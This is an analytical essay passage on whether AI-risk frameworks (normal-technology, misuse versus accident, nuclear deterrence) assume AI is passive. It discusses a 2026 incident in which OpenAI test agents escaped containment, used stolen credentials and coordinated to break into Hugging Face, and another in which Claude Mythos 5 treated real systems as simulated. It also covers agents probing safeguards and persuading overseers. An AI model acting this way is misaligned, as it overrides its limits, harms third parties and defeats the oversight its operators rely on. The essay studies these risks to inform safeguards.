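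Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on AI staying weak. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and argue that people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. For this they propose methods that engineers already use:

- audits before and during use;
- monitoring that alerts a person when a system departs from expected behaviour;
- fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state;
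- "least privilege", a rule from computer security that gives each user or program only the access its task requires;
- designs that let people reverse a system's actions.

They don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win.

They also compare AI with electricity to predict that its economic effects will take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. The procedure supports this, because different facts justify the two conclusions.

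### "Adoption takes decades"

Nearly 40 years passed between Thomas Edison's first central power station and the main gains in factory productivity. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan explained the delay. An old factory had one large steam engine that drove all its machines through gears and belts. Owners who simply replaced the engine with electric power gained little. The main gains came when owners realised that electricity could deliver power anywhere in the building and rearranged their machines around the production line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and managed workers.

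The inference from electricity works because the benefits depended on people reorganising their work, which they do slowly. That dependence had to do with owners, workers and laws, and would have been the same if electric current had been unpredictable or hard to switch off. So the fact that AI agents aren't passive doesn't undermine the inference. The inference also fits most of the industries and jobs to which Narayanan and Kapoor have since applied their framework, according to the index of their newsletter, *At a glance*.

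Narayanan said in the talk that reorganising work isn't a job for AI companies alone, just as it wasn't the electric utility's job to work out how factories should change. But electricity could not redesign a factory, while an AI agent might do part of the reorganising itself. It could read a firm's records, write the software that connects its systems, try a new way of handling orders and correct it when it fails. Narayanan's list of barriers includes unreliable agents, the work of connecting them to existing systems, unwritten knowledge, and regulation. Capable agents could reduce the work of connecting systems and perhaps the problem of unwritten knowledge. They can't approve themselves under a medical regulation, and a clinical trial that must follow patients for years will still take years. So agents that can put themselves to use would shorten the delay by different amounts in different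 industries.

Scott Alexander and colleagues argue in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) that the speed of adoption depends on the most aggressive adopters, not the most cautious. Hospitals took years to buy tools for predicting sepsis, but a study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that figures like this include mundane uses. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are too old to show how doctors use AI now.

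Alexander and colleagues argue more persuasively in their reply that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model in its own research at once, with little regulation and plenty of expertise. Slow adoption by hospitals would then be weak evidence about how fast AI itself improves. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even AI that improves itself would run into limits outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials. Their answer is convincing for medicine but less so for software or cyberattacks, which need no trials.

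The 2026 post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about what they are adopting. This is correct, and it explains why the inference mostly holds. It also means that slow adoption is not evidence that AI is easy to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar limit. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), discussed their view that AI belongs with electricity, the car and the internet. By their account, he agreed with them about jobs but not about risks. They responded in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that their case on misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. They say it never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for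 an organisation to change. They recommend paying people to report software flaws, helping hospitals and schools defend their systems, and screening orders for synthetic biology.

The incident at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with their framework. Their guide states that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Yet most of the agents that attacked the company ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI was still testing. If the test counts as a deployment, then a deployment can do harm without any slow-moving organisation having adopted the system.

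### "Engineers can keep it under control"

Electricity kills people, but engineers have made it fairly safe. A heater with a resistance of 23 ohms on a 230-volt supply draws 230/23 = 10 amperes, so an electrician can protect it with a fuse that melts above 13. If a fault sends 200 amperes through the fuse, it melts and the current stops. This works because the current doesn't adapt to the fuse, for example by settling just below the level that would melt it.

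The conclusion that engineers can control AI in the same way therefore assumes that the AI does not resist. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 of the 100 ways in which a system could cause some harm. A random fault gets past it one time in 100. An agent that tries the 100 ways one by one always gets past it, after about 50 attempts on average. Engineers who tested the safeguard only against random faults would greatly overestimate how well it stops such an agent.

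Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects to the comparison on other grounds, calling AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their guide that powerful technologies, such as cars and social media, have always had unpredictable effects on society. But early motorists knew how a car would respond to the steering wheel, even if they could not foresee suburbs. Narayanan's own research group has found that AI agents often don't respond this predictably. In his 2026 talk, he explained that an agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task. A firm can use the first agent for the tasks it handles well, but the second is of little use for work that nobody checks. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading models rose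 sharply, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Only some of Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards depend on AI being passive. Security engineers developed least privilege for people, who adapt, and an agent without a password to the payroll system can't log in to it. The agent might still steal a password, as OpenAI's agents did when they found exposed credentials. Audits depend more on passivity, because they assume that a system behaves the same way when nobody is auditing it. A fail-safe works only if something detects a malfunction, and an agent competently pursuing the wrong outcome may not trigger it. Computer security is therefore a better analogy than electricity for the argument about control, but its history is less reassuring because determined intruders often get in.

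Alexander and colleagues develop this objection with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided security threats into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password is enough against ordinary criminals but useless against Mossad. Besides using passwords, spy agencies try to make sure that their own staff are loyal. Alexander and colleagues agree that Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards are valuable while AI is near human ability, and might work indefinitely if AI stayed "minimally-intelligent and unagentic", but they doubt that it will. The joke exaggerates, because nobody has shown that a current agent is as resourceful as Mossad. But it does illustrate the point in dispute, which is how well a safeguard works against a capable system that is trying to get past it.

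One of Narayanan and Kapoor's two further arguments for control is that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved itself on less important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owner would shut it down long before giving it a factory to run. This argument works only if the system is predictable enough for its behaviour in small tasks to be a guide to its behaviour in large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a system might behave well only until it has more power. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internals. An employer who suspects an employee has no such advantage, but how much it helps developers depends on how well they can interpret what they find.

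Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument is that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the careful Waymo did better than the more aggressive Cruise and Uber. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that competing AI companies have an incentive to accept errors if that makes them faster. Both can be right, because a crash is easy to trace to a car company and immediately damages its reputation. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that market forces failed in social media, where harms are much harder to trace to a product.

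Their essay explicitly leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. That is a reasonable limit for one essay, but it excludes a hard case. The Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire, with no time for an audit and no customers who could switch to a safer supplier. A minister who cites the essay to show that armed forces can keep AI under control is applying it to a case it excludes.

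Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe their response to the summer's incidents, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They observe that the AI safety community has largely seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the outcomes people intend. Whichever view is right, neither community can base its answer on an analogy between AI and electricity.

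### The prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would have no meaningful advantage over trained people in persuading others to act against their own interests. They believed that human persuasion is already close to the best possible, and added that AI would be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how far AI models and several groups of people shifted opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or a model. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. After hours of practice against the AI that had beaten them,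 the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

This doesn't strictly refute the prediction. Giving a pound to charity hardly goes against anyone's interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test that used a £20 donation, because people often give voluntarily. The AI's effects also faded among participants whom the researchers contacted again. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

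The reasoning behind the prediction holds up less well. The essay says that machines beat people where speed matters, as in chess, and that speed is irrelevant in most areas. Speed mattered a great deal in these experiments. The AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. People might do better in speech, or with prepared text, which the experiment did not let them paste in.

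The result matters for non-resistance because an AI system could defeat a safeguard by persuading the person in charge of it. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, so the experiments show that the models can do it but not that they are inclined to. The experiments also suggest an easy precaution, which is to limit how much and how fast an AI system can write to the people who decide whether to stop it.

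### Is AI a tool or an agent?

Some writers think evidence about behaviour can't show that AI is an agent, because agency requires something that machines lack. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, responds to Harari's claim on American television that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan defends seeing AI as a tool rather than as a competitor or collaborator. On this view, agents act with forethought and intention, and regulate and reflect on their own conduct, which machines currently can't do. Margaryan also warns that talk of machine agency takes agency away from people and gives it to those who design and control the machines.

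Fernández-Macías (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, applies a similar view to OpenAI's agents. He argues that agency is the capacity to originate one's own goals, and that these agents broke out of their containment to serve an assigned goal more perfectly, not to escape that goal.

Both writers may be right about the word "agent", but neither the four tests nor the conclusions they support in the table depend on that word or on who chose the goal.

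Margaryan's warning about power is sound, since a company might prefer the public to blame its machine. The recommendation that AI "should remain firmly under human control" is also sound, but it is a different claim from describing AI as a tool. Narayanan similarly hopes that people will work with AI as a crane operator works with a crane, with the machine doing the heavy lifting and the person in control. A crane moves its load when the operator moves the levers. People who want AI to be a tool in that sense have to build it and use it that way, because calling it a tool doesn't give them that control.

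## Does dividing AI risk into misuse and accident assume a passive artifact?

People who write about AI policy often divide the harms AI might do into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that a user intentionally causes with an AI system, as when a fraudster clones someone's voice. An accident is harm from an AI system that no person intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits a wall.

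Dividing AI risk into misuse and accident covers every harm, because either some person meant the harm or nobody did. For guns, the two categories also cover everything that matters about intention, because a gun has no aims of its own. With an AI agent, people also have to ask whether the system itself steered towards the harm.

| | The system did not steer towards the harm | The system steered towards the harm |
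|---|---|---|
| A person intended the harm | A fraudster sends out letters that a language model wrote | A criminal tells an agent to rob a bank's customers, and the agent finds its own way in |
| Nobody intended the harm | A self-driving car misreads the road and hits a wall | An agent breaks into a company because that helps it finish an unrelated task |

An agent belongs in the right-hand column if it chooses a harmful step because that step leads to its goal, and looks for another step if someone blocks the first. Its goal need not be to cause harm.

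Dividing harms into misuse and accidents separates the rows of this table and ignores the columns. That doesn't matter if the right-hand column is empty, as it is for passive artifacts. The definitions therefore don't assume that AI is passive. People make that assumption when they reason that if nobody intended a harm, nothing was steering towards it, and choose their precautions accordingly.

### From Minsky's servants to heavy machinery

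The computer scientist Marvin Minsky wrote about this kind of accident in 1984, in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*. He warned that people who let a servant choose the means expose themselves to accidents, and may learn too late that the servant has misinterpreted their goals, "perhaps even maliciously". He mentioned the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Monkey's Paw, stories in which magic carries out a wish in a way nobody wanted. A malicious servant is far from a passive artifact, so Minsky's use of "accident" covered both columns of the table. In 2012 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

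*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of real-world AI systems. In its main example, a hypothetical cleaning robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision. Both are accidents by the paper's definition because the designers intended neither, though they call for different precautions. The owner can protect the vase by putting it on a shelf, but if the designers make it impossible to switch off the camera, the robot still has a reason to cover the lens.

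A 2023 forum post, *Proposal*, recommended describing the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues outcomes its makers did not intend, as a type of accident risk, like the risk of operating heavy machinery. In the post's invented conversation, Alice keeps assuming that Bob is worried about AI misuse. When he says "accident", she immediately thinks of car crashes and industrial accidents, and wants to learn more. The post adds that society is stricter about heavy machinery than about AI, since the rules for machinery require more than one expert's brilliant safety plan or the makers' good intentions. It also warns against attributing human irrationality, morality or desires to AI: "It is just a machine after all".

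The post describes a machine that kills people to achieve its goal. But Alice then asks whether Bob wants more laboratory testing, and he replies that even testing is risky because the damage could spread far beyond the laboratory. He doesn't mention that the system, unlike a drill or conveyor belt, might behave differently in the laboratory than outside it. The comparison with machinery helps Alice understand that nobody wants the disaster, but it gives her the wrong idea of how to prevent it. One commenter objected that the situation sounded more like war than an accident, because the enemy's agency makes it frightening. That goes too far for most current systems, but the comparison does omit agency.

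### Structural risk

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already criticised the division on other grounds in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They argue that people who think in terms of misuse and accidents look only at the last step before a harm, where someone abuses the technology or a system misbehaves. These people try to prevent misuse by changing a malicious person's motives or access, and accidents by making engineers more careful and competent. But in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same.

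Their example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a person in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped avoid the death, but less pressure from competitors and within the company would have helped too.

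Structural risk is the risk of harm that comes mainly from incentives and competition, with no single party at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Their remedies are regulation, legal liability and international norms, which change everyone's incentives together.

This is a real gap in the division, but it has little to do with whether the technology is passive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also use the example of Europe's railways in 1914. By one much-debated account, the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the First World War. The trains ran as intended. If a passive technology like a railway can create structural risk, adding a structural category doesn't help to classify a system that steers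 towards a harm. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe contrast "structure" with "agency", they mean the agency of malicious users and careless engineers.

### Krueger's objection and the replies

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks most of the risk that AI will destroy humanity ("x-risk") is structural, like climate change. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that both words are misleading. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. "Accident" suggests something unforeseeable and absolves the developers, some of whom knew about the danger and accepted it for a large personal benefit. He asks people to stop using the pair without caveats.

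Several readers replied that "accident" means only that nobody wanted the outcome. Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounded more like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger agreed this was a good point, but worried that people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less careful.

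Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the distinction as a description of what the people who switched on the AI wanted. He wrote that newcomers tend to assume anyone worried about AI is worried about villains, even after he has told them 25 times that he isn't. He also noted that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger argued that if a would-be dictator's AI escapes his control, the result counts as an accident, because the dictator's wishes make no difference to what happens.

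Shah and Byrnes are right that an accident can be someone's fault. But Byrnes gave up the division as a guide to existential risk. He imagined a war in which AI systems on both sides do what their generals want, and the crossfire kills everyone. This need not involve a bad actor misusing AI, and both systems have obeyed. Byrnes still thought it useful to ask whether an AI does what its designers specifically intended or something they never wanted. That question is about the system's conduct, but only about whether it matches what humans want.

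Most of this argument was about blame, and only one exchange below Krueger's post touched on what kind of thing AI is. A commenter defended the categories by applying them to guns, saying that safety protocols prevent accidents with prop guns, better laws and security prevent school shootings, and better international relations prevent wars. Krueger replied that AI is "highly non-analogous with guns", and the commenter agreed, especially about AI that chooses its actions for their consequences. All three remedies change what people do, which is enough for guns because people make all the decisions.

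### Categories for what the system does

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and two colleagues proposed a scheme in 2023 that includes the system itself as a source of harm. They divide catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and trace them to intentional, environmental, accidental and internal causes respectively. An internal cause is one that arises within the AI, for example when it exploits a flawed measure of success or its goals change over time. Their remedies include restricting access to the most dangerous systems, regulation and international cooperation, a strong safety culture in companies, and research on controlling AI.

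They also explain how the causes combine. For example, a company in a race might spend less on information security, and thieves might then steal its model and use it in an attack. But the word "internal" only describes where a cause is located, so it applies equally to metal fatigue in an aeroplane. Hendrycks's rogue AIs differ from metal fatigue because they pursue goals.

Rohin Shah and his colleagues at Google DeepMind later drew up a scheme that takes account of this. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because that determines which precautions will work:

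- Misuse means that a user tells the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. The remedies are to train the model to refuse, limit who can use it, watch for attacks and protect the weights from theft.
- Misalignment means that the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. The remedies are better oversight in training and, in case that fails, precautions that treat the system as an untrusted insider.
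- A mistake means that the system causes harm without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance. The remedies are testing, gradual deployment and ordinary safety engineering.
- Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and call for new norms and institutions.

In this scheme, what most people call AI accidents fall under both misalignment and mistakes. The accompanying diagram lists "The AI is an adversary" as the main driver of misalignment and the complexity of the real world as that of mistakes. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their detailed plan, partly because standard safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They don't think the same methods are enough for an adversary.

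The definition depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. In their sense, a system knows about a harm if the reason for the harm lies within the system or its training, so that one could in principle predict it from there. If an AI tells a joke about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral, the reason for the harm lies in the user's surroundings, so this is a mistake. If a system rejects loan applications because of the applicants' ethnic group, the reason lies within the system, so this is misalignment. So is fraud by a trading system whose training rewarded undetected fraud and which has come to "honestly believe" that its fraud was legitimate.

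Applying this broad sense does not require anyone to settle whether a machine is conscious or to trust its account of its own motives. But "adversary" is a poor description of much of the category. The biased loan system, for example, does not look for a new way to turn people down when an auditor corrects it. The precautions against an untrusted insider are most needed for misaligned systems that resist correction. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas overlap and are not exhaustive. They leave out the developer who builds a harmful system on purpose, because they define both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's wishes.

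The International AI Safety Report 2026 has a simpler scheme of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. These are roughly misuse, accidents and structural risk. The article describes malfunctions as cases where systems "fail or operate outside intended parameters". The report's section on malfunctions covers both unreliable systems, such as those that make up facts, and the loss of human control over AI, but these are nearly opposite problems. Making a system more capable usually helps if it invents facts, but makes matters worse if it is competently pursuing the wrong outcome.

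### Who is supposed to intend the harm?

A scheme can also record who causes a harm separately from whether the harm was intended. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They revised a 2016 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which already distinguished external causes from dangers that arise within the AI, until it fitted their material. In their version, the cause of a risk can be a human, an AI system or something else, such as an interaction between the two. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one.

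They could classify 1,480 of the risks in this way. The table shows the shares of these that arise after deployment, when ordinary users have the system. It omits risks with another or an unclear cause.

| Cause of the risk | Intentional | Unintentional | Intent unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| AI system | 5% | 14% | 9% |

These frameworks present 18 of the 25 risks they attribute to people as intentional, compared with 5 of the 28 they attribute to AI systems. They still usually depict people as meaning harm and AI systems as going wrong, even though they attribute slightly more risks to AI than to people.

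The figures count entries in published lists and don't measure how likely or serious each harm is. One reviewer classified each risk, following the original wording, and nobody outside the team has yet tested whether others would classify the risks the same way. The figures are reasonably current, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository, lists its latest update as December 2025 in its index.

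### Classifying the attack on Hugging Face

The schemes give different answers for the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

| Scheme | Where the attack belongs | Remedies that go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and accident | Accident | Testing, more robust systems, more careful engineers |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, possibly with structural causes | The same, plus regulation and liability |
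| Hendrycks and colleagues | Internal cause, with an accidental one | Research on control, and a better safety culture |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | Better oversight in training, and treating agents as untrusted insiders |
| International AI Safety Report | Malfunction | Several layers of safeguards |
| Slattery and colleagues | AI, intentional, before deployment | Technical standards for AI systems |

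"Accident" is accurate, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack. Engineers who thought of the incident this way would make some good repairs, such as isolating the test properly and removing the impossible tasks. But they would have less reason to ask what the same agents might do in the next test, with different gaps in its defences. The structural label may also be accurate, but supporting it requires evidence that commercial pressure influenced how OpenAI ran the test, and the published investigation of the agents' behaviour doesn't settle that.

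Misalignment fits best. Many of the agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway, so they acted knowingly in a fairly ordinary sense as well as in Shah and colleagues' broad sense. The remedies for misalignment would also have been useful. A company that distrusts an employee limits that person's passwords and watches for messages to accomplices, and the same precautions apply to agents that used stolen credentials and a shared message board.

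Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify because the prompts wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. The incidents therefore seem to resemble the joke at the funeral, where the system lacks a crucial fact. That description reasonably fits the research model that took the internet for a replica and stopped when it realised its error. But Claude Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. If training produced that habit, the case resembles the trading system that believes in its own honesty, and it counts as misalignment even though the model never stated that it was attacking anyone real.

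In the repository's terms, the attack was an intentional act by AI systems, and it counts as pre-deployment because only OpenAI was using the agents. Fewer than 2% of the classified risks combine these three features. Risks from many AI systems acting together, as these agents did, appear in only 7% of the frameworks. Incidents of this kind had therefore rarely appeared in these lists.

### Was it a "normal accident"?

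*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, connects the incident to the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of the "normal accident". Perrow developed the idea in a 1984 book, prompted by the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve there had stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it was shut, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Good management can't remove the danger, because it comes from the design of the whole system.

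The attack on Hugging Face has the first of these features, because a flawed benchmark, shared infrastructure and a password exposed on the internet were all ordinary faults that did serious damage only in combination. It lacks the second, because more than two days passed between the agents' first messages and their entry into Hugging Face's systems, which left time for someone to stop them.

More importantly, the stuck valve and the misleading light at Three Mile Island combined by chance, whereas OpenAI's agents looked for faults and connected the ones they found. An estimate based on how often faults coincide by chance would therefore be far too low for these agents.

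FAI's main recommendation doesn't depend on this difference. FAI argues that governments and companies should build response teams for incidents with AI agents, like the one that followed a runaway program in 1988, and that banning whole categories of experiments would be a mistake. That November a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it copy itself out of control, and it reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the network. Administrators who mostly didn't know one another worked out a defence overnight. A permanent response team at Carnegie Mellon University was announced five weeks later and began with four part-time workers. Such teams are a good idea whether or not AI is passive, because they help victims find out what happened. Hugging Face, for example, had gone to the FBI without knowing who had attacked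 it.

The essay is less convincing when it suggests that society should welcome such incidents for their lessons. Once researchers at Berkeley and MIT had taken Morris's program apart, they knew what every copy would do. The record of one group of agents is less useful for predicting the behavior of the next group, which may run on a different model and meet different obstacles.

FAI acknowledges that Perrow himself concluded from normal accidents that society should redesign some systems and abandon others. He wanted to give up nuclear power altogether. FAI replies that living with occasional failures can be cheaper than rebuilding a technology. That may be true of the internet, but a test of hacking skills is much easier to rebuild. A developer can run each agent on a separate machine with no route to the internet, so that an agent that looks for faults in other people's systems cannot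 reach them.

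## Do nuclear arms-control analogies assume that states decide on use?

People who want to stop rival governments from taking dangerous risks with AI often turn to the history of nuclear weapons. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, thanks partly to threats, treaties, inspectors and locks. Most of these work by influencing whoever could order an attack, because a warhead doesn't launch itself. Lessons from nuclear history may therefore depend, like the saying about knives, on someone deciding to use the weapon, in this case a government.

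### What researchers take from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorted them into four problem areas:

- **The early years of a technology.** The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb. He concludes that AI developers can't count on a secret lead that would give them time for safety work at the end.
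- **International security and strategy.** One model of a technology race suggests that spending on safety can raise the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Many authors consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.
- **Safety regulation within a country.** Some authors recommend a rule from nuclear power, under which the operator must show that a risk is below a threshold before going ahead.

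Hatz also lists the differences these authors see between the two technologies. AI is software, while bombs require physical material. AI progresses faster. Private firms lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. AI is harder to monitor, so it is harder to verify that a country is keeping an agreement. There is also no consensus about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

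These differences do not include the possibility that an AI system does harm nobody ordered. Hatz's list is a summary, so individual works may well discuss this possibility. Hatz also left out works that only propose extending existing agreements to AI weapons or to AI that advises commanders, and their authors had the most reason to raise it. But *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that rejects most of the analogy, omits it too. The article lists ten things that are true only of AI, such as being general-purpose and often openly available. The item closest to AI acting by itself is that it "can resemble human intelligence".

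Hatz argues that the differences between nuclear weapons and AI matter less than critics suppose, because authors often use nuclear history without copying its policies. They use it to find concepts, learn from past mistakes and make bold proposals easier to discuss. Many of the lessons do apply to AI. A plan that fails because rivals think it unfair, for example, could fail for the same reason with any technology. Concepts are less safe to borrow, because a word like "deterrence" implies that there is someone to deter.

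### How deterrence works

To deter someone is to prevent an action by threatening a cost. In the simplest model, a government is considering a nuclear attack from which it expects a gain G. Retaliation would cost it C, and it believes that the probability of retaliation is p. It holds back when the expected cost is greater than the gain:

p × C > G

Suppose a government values the gain from attacking (G) at 40 and the loss from retaliation (C) at 100. If it thinks retaliation is 90% likely, the expected loss is 90 and it holds back. If it thinks a surprise attack would destroy most of the enemy's missiles, so that retaliation is only 30% likely, the expected loss is 30 and the attack seems worthwhile. The break-even probability is G/C, here 40%. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines, which are hard to find, to keep their rivals' estimate of the chance of retaliation well above that point.

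Real leaders don't do this arithmetic, and some are reckless or badly informed. But the model is still useful because it shows that a threat can work only if someone is choosing whether to attack, expects the rival to carry out the threat, and cares about the result.

### When the system itself acts

If an AI system in charge of some weapons could launch an attack that nobody in its government ordered, the government's fear of retaliation would not affect the decision to launch, because the government would not be making it. That fear would affect the government's earlier decision about whether to put the system in charge.

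Suppose faster reactions are worth 10 to the government, and it thinks there is a 5% chance that the system will attack on its own. If retaliation is 90% likely and would mean a loss of 100, as before, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5. That is less than 10, so the government deploys the system. Its rival can't do much to prevent this by making the threat firmer, since certain retaliation raises the expected loss only to 5. The government would hold back only if it thought the chance of the system attacking on its own was above 10/(0.9 × 100), or about 11%.

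The result therefore depends on how likely the government thinks such an attack is, and governments may disagree widely about that. Hatz lists the lack of agreement on AI's dangers as an obstacle to treaties, and it is also an obstacle to deterrence. The threat still gives the government a reason to take precautions. Precautions that cut the chance from 5% to 1% would reduce the expected cost from 4.5 to 0.9, so they would be worth buying at any price below 3.6.

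One could instead try to deter the system. An AI agent gains by making progress towards its outcome, so a punishment harms it only by setting that outcome back. Shutting down an agent that could otherwise finish its task takes away whatever finishing is worth to it. But an agent whose task is impossible without breaking the rules loses nothing by being shut down. Its loss from punishment, C, is then zero, and so is its expected loss, p × C, however likely the punishment is. OpenAI's agents were in roughly this position in July 2026, and several of them accepted experiments that would probably end their own runs.

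The probability p is also the decision-maker's own estimate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 treated a real company's systems as part of a simulation, and a warning about real consequences has little effect on a system that explains away the evidence that they are real. A system that planned far ahead and cared about its future options might still respond to threats much as governments do. But nobody can assume that it would, and the nuclear case offers no evidence either way, because nuclear threats are aimed at governments rather than weapons.

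Unordered attacks would also weaken deterrence between governments, because a government could order an attack and blame its AI. If the victim accepts that excuse 60% of the time and doesn't retaliate when it does, the probability of retaliation falls from 90% to 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. With a gain of 40 from attacking and a loss of 100 from retaliation, an attack breaks even at a 40% chance of retaliation, so a deliberate attack would now seem worthwhile. Potential victims can prevent this by announcing that they will hold governments responsible for whatever their systems do, but that commits them to retaliating for some accidents.

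### Chips, inspectors and the Baruch Plan

Other nuclear analogies depend much less on who decides on use. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and bomb-makers usually want about 90%. Reaching that level takes large numbers of centrifuges. A country without centrifuges or plutonium can't build a bomb, whatever its leaders want, so limits on material work without changing anyone's decision about use.

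Some researchers want to control advanced computer chips in the same way. A proposed programme called "Chips for Peace" is modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". It would share the benefits of AI with countries that join and restrict chips for those that don't. These controls don't depend on governments deciding how AI acts, because a developer without enough chips can't train a dangerous system, whether or not that system would be obedient. Hatz reports two limits that proponents of chip controls acknowledge. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear parallel. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run them on far fewer chips than training required.

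A third limit appears if the AI system can act on its own. Uranium can't acquire the equipment used to enrich it, but an AI agent with stolen credentials might run on someone else's computers, and a regulator who tracks chip sales would see nothing unusual. Chip controls are therefore strongest before anyone has trained a dangerous system.

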